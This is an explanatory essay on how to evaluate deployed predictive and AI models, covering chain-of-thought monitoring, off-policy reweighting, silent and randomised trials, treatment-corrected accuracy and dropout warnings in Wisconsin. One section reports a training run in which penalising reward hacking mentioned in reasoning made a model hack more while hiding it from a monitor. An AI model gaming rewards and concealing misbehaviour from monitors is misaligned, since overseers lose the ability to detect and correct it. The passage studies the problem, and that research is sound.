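The method can't find a preference that doesn't show in the choices people made. For example, if the two replies in every pair are equally flattering, the choices between them contain no information about flattery. The method also needs pairs of replies, so it would not apply directly to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings like those OpenAI used for GPT-4o. Developers can use it to look for faults in the objective before training anything, which they can't do with a heat map or an auditing game, but someone still has to read the list and decide that a preference against refusals is a fault.

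### When training acts on the explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers use this reasoning as an explanation and read it, or have other models read it, for signs of misbehaviour. A developer who finds a fault this way may be tempted to penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions the fault. Training can reduce that penalty by teaching the model either to stop misbehaving or to stop writing about it. If the misbehaviour still earns reward, the model can keep that reward and avoid the penalty only by misbehaving without mentioning it.

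In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

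Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the number rose by the same 26%, to 126. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded an improvement even though hacking had increased.

In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the process that gave the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline. Both experiments were small and took place outside the training of any released model, so the figures may not carry over to larger runs. But the mechanism is general, and filtering the booking assistant's training data had a similar effect.

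Google's stated policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the safety report, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks such precautions have so far kept reasoning useful for monitoring. He also thinks monitoring is getting harder for other reasons, possibly including indirect pressure. For example, training that rewards innocent-sounding final answers might make the reasoning sound innocent too.

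Optimising an explanation is less risky if the reward depends on whether the explanation is true. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and scored the answers against what the models did after the edit, so a model couldn't earn the reward by sounding harmless. The trained models became substantially better at such predictions, including on prompts from a new source and on exam questions with a hint in the prompt. Results were weaker and mixed when the researchers trained models to write full explanations of their behaviour, which could alert a developer to a cause nobody had thought to test.

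## Ways to measure deployed performance

Even a faithful explanation of a model covers only the model, while outcomes after deployment also depend on how people respond to it. Measuring the model's effect on those outcomes requires comparing them with and without the model, or making assumptions in place of that comparison.

| Method | Question it answers | Main assumption | Self-caused shift it misses |
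|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting logged decisions | How would another policy have done on past cases? | The file contains whatever guided the old decisions, and the old policy sometimes took every action the new one would | Changes in the cases that arrive later |
| Silent trial | Is the model accurate on current cases? | Cases after launch will resemble those in the trial | All of it, since nobody responds to the predictions |
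| Randomised trial | Does using the model improve outcomes? | What happens to one group does not affect the other | Responses that take longer than the trial or need full-scale use |
| Causal correction | How accurate would the predictions be if nobody acted on them? | The records include every common cause of treatment and outcome | Changes in the features or in how staff record the outcome |
| Comparison at a cutoff | What does crossing the cutoff do for people close to it? | Nothing else changes at the cutoff | Effects on people far from the cutoff, or on everyone at once |

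### Reweighting logged decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would have done, using records of decisions made under an old one. The simplest version weights each recorded outcome by how much more or less often the new policy would have taken the same action:

estimated average outcome = (1/n) Σ yᵢ · π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / p(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ describes case i, aᵢ is the action taken and yᵢ is the outcome. The old policy took that action with probability p, and the new one would take it with probability π.

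Suppose a clinic has two groups of 500 patients, and treats each patient in group A with probability 0.8 and each in group B with probability 0.2. Of the 400 it treats in A, 320 recover, and of the 100 it treats in B, 40 recover. The raw recovery rate among treated patients is 360 out of 500, or 72%. But four-fifths of the treated patients come from group A, where treated patients recover more often, so 72% overestimates the recovery rate if the clinic treated everyone.

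Under that policy π is 1 for treatment, so each recovery in A counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each recovery in B counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. The estimate is

(320 × 1.25 + 40 × 5) / 1,000 = 60%

which is the average of the two groups' recovery rates, 80% and 40%. The correction for covariate shift works in the same way, except that it reweights kinds of applicants instead of actions.

Large weights make the estimate imprecise. If the clinic had treated patients in group B with probability 0.01, about five treated patients would represent all 500, and one more recovery among the five would raise the estimate by ten percentage points. If it had never treated anyone in B, the weight would be one divided by zero, which is undefined. We could then conclude from the records only that treating everyone would lead to a recovery rate between 40% and 90%, depending on how many people in group B would recover.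 A company can avoid this problem by having its system occasionally choose at random and by logging the probability of each choice.

The probabilities also have to account for everything that guided the decisions. If doctors chose the strongest-looking patients in group B, and the file doesn't record how strong patients looked, 40% is too high for the group as a whole. The loan officer who knew which applicants had a reliable client would cause the same error.

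Even with perfect records, the formula assumes that the new policy would face the same cases as the old one. Suppose the treatment is an antibiotic, and treating everyone would breed resistant bacteria within a year, so that fewer patients recover. The log comes from a clinic that treated half its patients, so no weighting of those records will produce the lower recovery rate.

If the log follows each patient through several decisions, an evaluator can multiply the weights from each step to account for how earlier decisions affect that patient's later condition. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of decisions grows. If the old policy had a 1/2 chance of choosing the planned action at each of ten steps, only about one record in 1,000 would match the whole plan. The method also leaves out effects on other people, such as the spread of resistant infections or loan applicants learning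 what a lender rewards.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a model makes predictions about new cases as they arrive, but the people making the decisions don't see the predictions. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials and off-policy evaluation for choosing among medical models, because randomised trials are expensive.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data, but 0.50 when the researchers ran it silently on 523 kidneys from August to December 2020. At the threshold they had chosen, the model flagged every kidney.

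The new patients were younger, and more of their blocked kidneys were on the right. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, since the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Once the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs too, the AUC rose to about 0.85. They retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial with 711 kidneys, in which the AUC was 0.91. At the chosen threshold, the model still flagged almost half of the kidneys that didn't need surgery.

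The silent trial revealed this fault before the model could affect any patient. A random split of the original images could not have revealed it. But the trial did not test how surgeons would respond to the model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had an operation to relieve the blockage. A surgeon who sees a high predicted risk may be more likely to operate, and the prediction would then be counted as correct even if the operation was unnecessary.

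*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on medical AI in use, describes the way hospitals run silent trials as variable and not yet standardised, so the results of two trials may not be comparable. The results can also include the effects of an older model that the hospital is still using.

### Withholding predictions at random

A randomised trial can measure both a model's accuracy and its benefit. In the constructed example of a preventive drug, a model flagged patients with a 40% risk of death, and the drug reduced that risk to 10%. If the hospital shows doctors the flag for a random 500 of 1,000 such patients, about 50 of those 500 die, compared with about 200 of the 500 whose flag stays hidden. The death rate in the hidden group confirms the 40% prediction, and the difference between the groups shows that acting on the prediction prevents deaths. The counterfactual oracle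 is also tested by withholding its predictions, since it receives a score only for answers that nobody reads.

A recent trial tested the CONCERN Early Warning System, which uses nurses' records to predict whether a hospital patient is getting worse. The software also ran in the control group but didn't notify clinicians, according to Veeva's *CONCERN Clinical Decision Support CDS System*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the trial randomised 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. In units with the warnings, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death per 250 admissions.

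In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the researcher Sarah Rossetti says the CONCERN system makes nurses' expert instincts visible to the whole care team. If so, it may help without detecting anything the nurses had missed. The first Epic sepsis model also seemed to pick up clinicians' suspicions, which made its AUC misleading. But CONCERN may save patients by passing on nurses' worries, and only a trial that measures outcomes could show that it does.

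Hidden scores also let researchers compare similar patients in the two groups. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports a randomised trial of software that alerts doctors to high-risk heart tracings. Among patients with such tracings, 0.2% died of heart problems in the alert group and 2.4% in the control group. The estimated reduction was 93%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 44% to 99% because there were so few deaths. The alert group also received more intensive care, which may explain the difference.

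Random assignment can give the wrong answer if one group's treatment affects the other. Suppose a school has 40 tutoring places, and every two places produce one extra graduate. The school shows teachers the dropout-risk scores of a random 100 of its 200 struggling pupils, and the teachers give all 40 places to those pupils. That group gains 20 graduates and the other gains none, so the trial shows a benefit of 20 percentage points, even though the places would have produced 20 extra graduates without the scores.

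This effect is called spillover. Researchers can reduce it by randomising whole schools, cities or hospital units, as the CONCERN trial did with hospital units. This makes the estimates less precise, because patients in one unit share staff and routines, so 60,000 admissions to 74 units provide less information than 60,000 independent cases.

A small trial can also miss responses that appear only when use is widespread. If a bank tries a new credit model on 1% of applicants, few people have reason to find out what raises their scores. The bank then measures the model's error on a distribution close to the old one instead of measuring the model's performative risk.

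Trials can also be too short to measure long-term effects. The user trial of the GPT-4o update did not last long enough to record what happens when a model agrees with users for months, and trials in schools rarely last until pupils graduate. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes two randomised trials of software that warns schools about likely dropouts. One followed 73 schools for a year and found slightly less chronic absence, but no change in suspensions or low grades. The other followed 41 schools for two years, with similar results. Neither trial was long enough to show whether more pupils finished four years of high school.

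### Correcting for treatment

Most evaluations of medical models in use have not been randomised. In *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems*, Lee, Shah and colleagues (2020) reviewed 44 studies published up to mid-2019. Twelve did not measure patients' outcomes. Among the other 32, 22 reported an improvement, but most of the 44 studies were observational.

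*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* explains why such results are hard to interpret. In one study of sepsis alerts, deaths in hospital were 18.7% lower among patients for whom staff confirmed the alert within three hours. But staff may respond faster when patients are more obviously ill or more nurses are on shift, and both affect survival regardless of the alert.

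Monitoring a deployed model's accuracy can mislead because treatment changes the outcomes. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how large the resulting error could be. They took a published model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients, with an AUC of 0.86, and assumed that extra treatment would prevent the bad outcome in some of the patients it flagged. As treatment became more common and more effective, the measured AUC fell to as little as 0.24, although the model and its predictions had not changed. It fell below 0.5 because the flagged patients now mostly avoided the outcome, and the remaining cases were patients the model had ranked low.

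They propose estimating how many bad outcomes the model's use has prevented and adding them back. The share of alerts that would have been correct without any response is

corrected share = observed share − (model's effect on the outcome rate) / (share of patients with an alert)

Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients and 80 of those 200 deteriorate, so 40% of its alerts look correct. Since the launch, doctors have treated 80 more patients than before, and treatment lowers the risk of deterioration by 25 percentage points. The model has therefore prevented 20 cases, lowering the outcome rate among all 1,000 patients by 0.02. Without the added treatment, 100 of the 200 flagged patients would have deteriorated, so the corrected share is 0.40 + 0.02/0.20 = 50%.

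A second simulation had 100 doctors and a million patients. Once the treatment rate had risen by 16 percentage points, the observed share of alerts that were correct was off by about 65% of its true value. Sensitivity, the share of cases that the model flagged, was off by about 40%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true ones.

The correction depends on knowing how well the treatment works. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so a plain comparison of treated and untreated patients makes treatment look less effective than it is. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the records, but they can't test whether the records contain every difference that matters. If they estimated the benefit in the example at 10 points instead of the true 25, the corrected share would be 44% instead of 50%.

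The simulation doesn't test this weakness. Its patients' risk depended partly on facts that only the doctors could see, but the settings kept those facts from affecting whom the doctors treated. The assumption was therefore true by construction, but real doctors do act on what they see at the bedside.

Ansari and colleagues also assume the model affects care only through its alerts. If nurses spend more time with flagged patients and less with the others, some unflagged patients may get worse because of the model, and the correction would not account for this. The method handles one prediction per patient, so it doesn't directly suit a sepsis score that updates several times an hour. It also can't distinguish an illness that treatment prevented from one that staff recorded differently.

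Withholding predictions at random would make these assumptions unnecessary. Ansari and colleagues object that once a tool has become part of normal care, patients without its predictions could be at risk or get less than their fair share of attention. This objection is weaker before the tool's benefit is known, which is a reason to randomise at launch.

### Replacing a score that doctors already use

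Scotland's health service calculates a score called SPARRA every month for almost the entire population. The score predicts a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year, and family doctors can use it to plan extra care. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes a fourth version, developed from the records of about 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018. Its AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.78 for the third version. Among the 50,000 people each version ranked at highest risk, the new one identified about 4,000 more who were later admitted.

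Doctors had been using version 3 throughout those years, so version 4 was trained on outcomes that version 3 had already influenced. Suppose patients with a certain condition have a 40% chance of admission under ordinary care. Version 3 predicts 40%, their doctors arrange more check-ups, and the rate falls to 25%. Version 4 is trained on those outcomes and predicts 25%. If it simply replaced version 3, doctors could conclude that these patients no longer needed the extra check-ups, and the rate would go back up.

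The replacement would score better on held-out data. On records from these years, predicting 25% for this group gives an average squared error of 0.1875, while predicting 40% gives 0.21. Some of version 4's measured advantage could come from this effect. Liley and colleagues could not find out how much, because doctors throughout Scotland had access to the old score, so there was no way to observe care without it.

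They suggest giving doctors the higher of the two scores. Patients in the example would keep their 40%, and a patient whose risk version 3 had missed would get the higher figure from version 4. In their data this made the AUC and calibration slightly worse, which they accept so that past care doesn't cause anyone's risk to be underestimated. However, the rule doesn't distinguish between a risk that doctors have reduced and one that has fallen for another reason, such as a better drug. A fifth version would also learn from years in which doctors had acted on the combined score, so the problem would return.

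### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's education department ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. Each year the software estimated every middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time and labelled the pupil low, moderate or high risk. School counsellors used the labels to decide whom to help first. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, nobody systematically recorded what help the pupils then received.

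Perdomo and colleagues checked the predictions for about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of those labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high risk. The AUC was 0.80, down from an early estimate of 0.86. Helping high-risk pupils graduate would lower the AUC, but probably not by this much. A rough calculation from the three groups suggests that raising the graduation rate of high-risk pupils by five percentage points would lower the AUC by only about 0.02.

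The scores ranked pupils well overall but understated their chance of graduating, and more so for White pupils. Among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80%, White pupils had scores of around 0.35 and other pupils had scores of around 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have helped these White pupils before other pupils who were equally at risk.

Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff, to test whether the labels helped anyone. The software added a margin of about three percentage points to each pupil's predicted chance of graduating and gave a high-risk label if the total was below 78.5%. Pupils with totals of 78.4% and 78.6% are almost alike, but only the first pupil gets the label. A jump in graduation rates at the cutoff is therefore probably an effect of the label.

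Among 1,888 pupils within one point of the cutoff, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6), so the label may have had no effect or a large one. Labeling pupils moderate risk instead of low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). After nine years of accurate statewide predictions, it was still unclear whether they had any effect.

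The design also has limits that adding more pupils would not fix. It measures the label's effect on pupils near the cutoff, who may respond differently from those at much higher risk. If labelled pupils took tutoring places from pupils just above the cutoff, the jump would exaggerate the benefit, as in the trial with 40 places. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used the same design with hospital patients and had a clearer result. Among 9,938 patients, the alert-based programme reduced the risk of an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points.

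Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual predictions. They trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, spending and local income. They then looked at the 11% of held-out pupils that each model ranked as most at risk. In the full model's group, 61% graduated, compared with 68% in the simpler model's group, so the full model was better at finding future dropouts.

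But suppose the available help adds five percentage points to the chance of graduating for anyone who isn't already almost certain to graduate. With about 65,000 pupils in a year group, helping the 11% at highest risk would produce roughly 360 more graduates, whichever model was used to select them. The simpler model would miss struggling pupils in good schools, and the full model would be more useful if help worked best for pupils at greatest risk. Perdomo and colleagues found no sign that the effect of help varied with risk, though their estimates were imprecise. They conclude that the main obstacle in Wisconsin is finding help that works, because the pupils who need it are easy to locate. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts.
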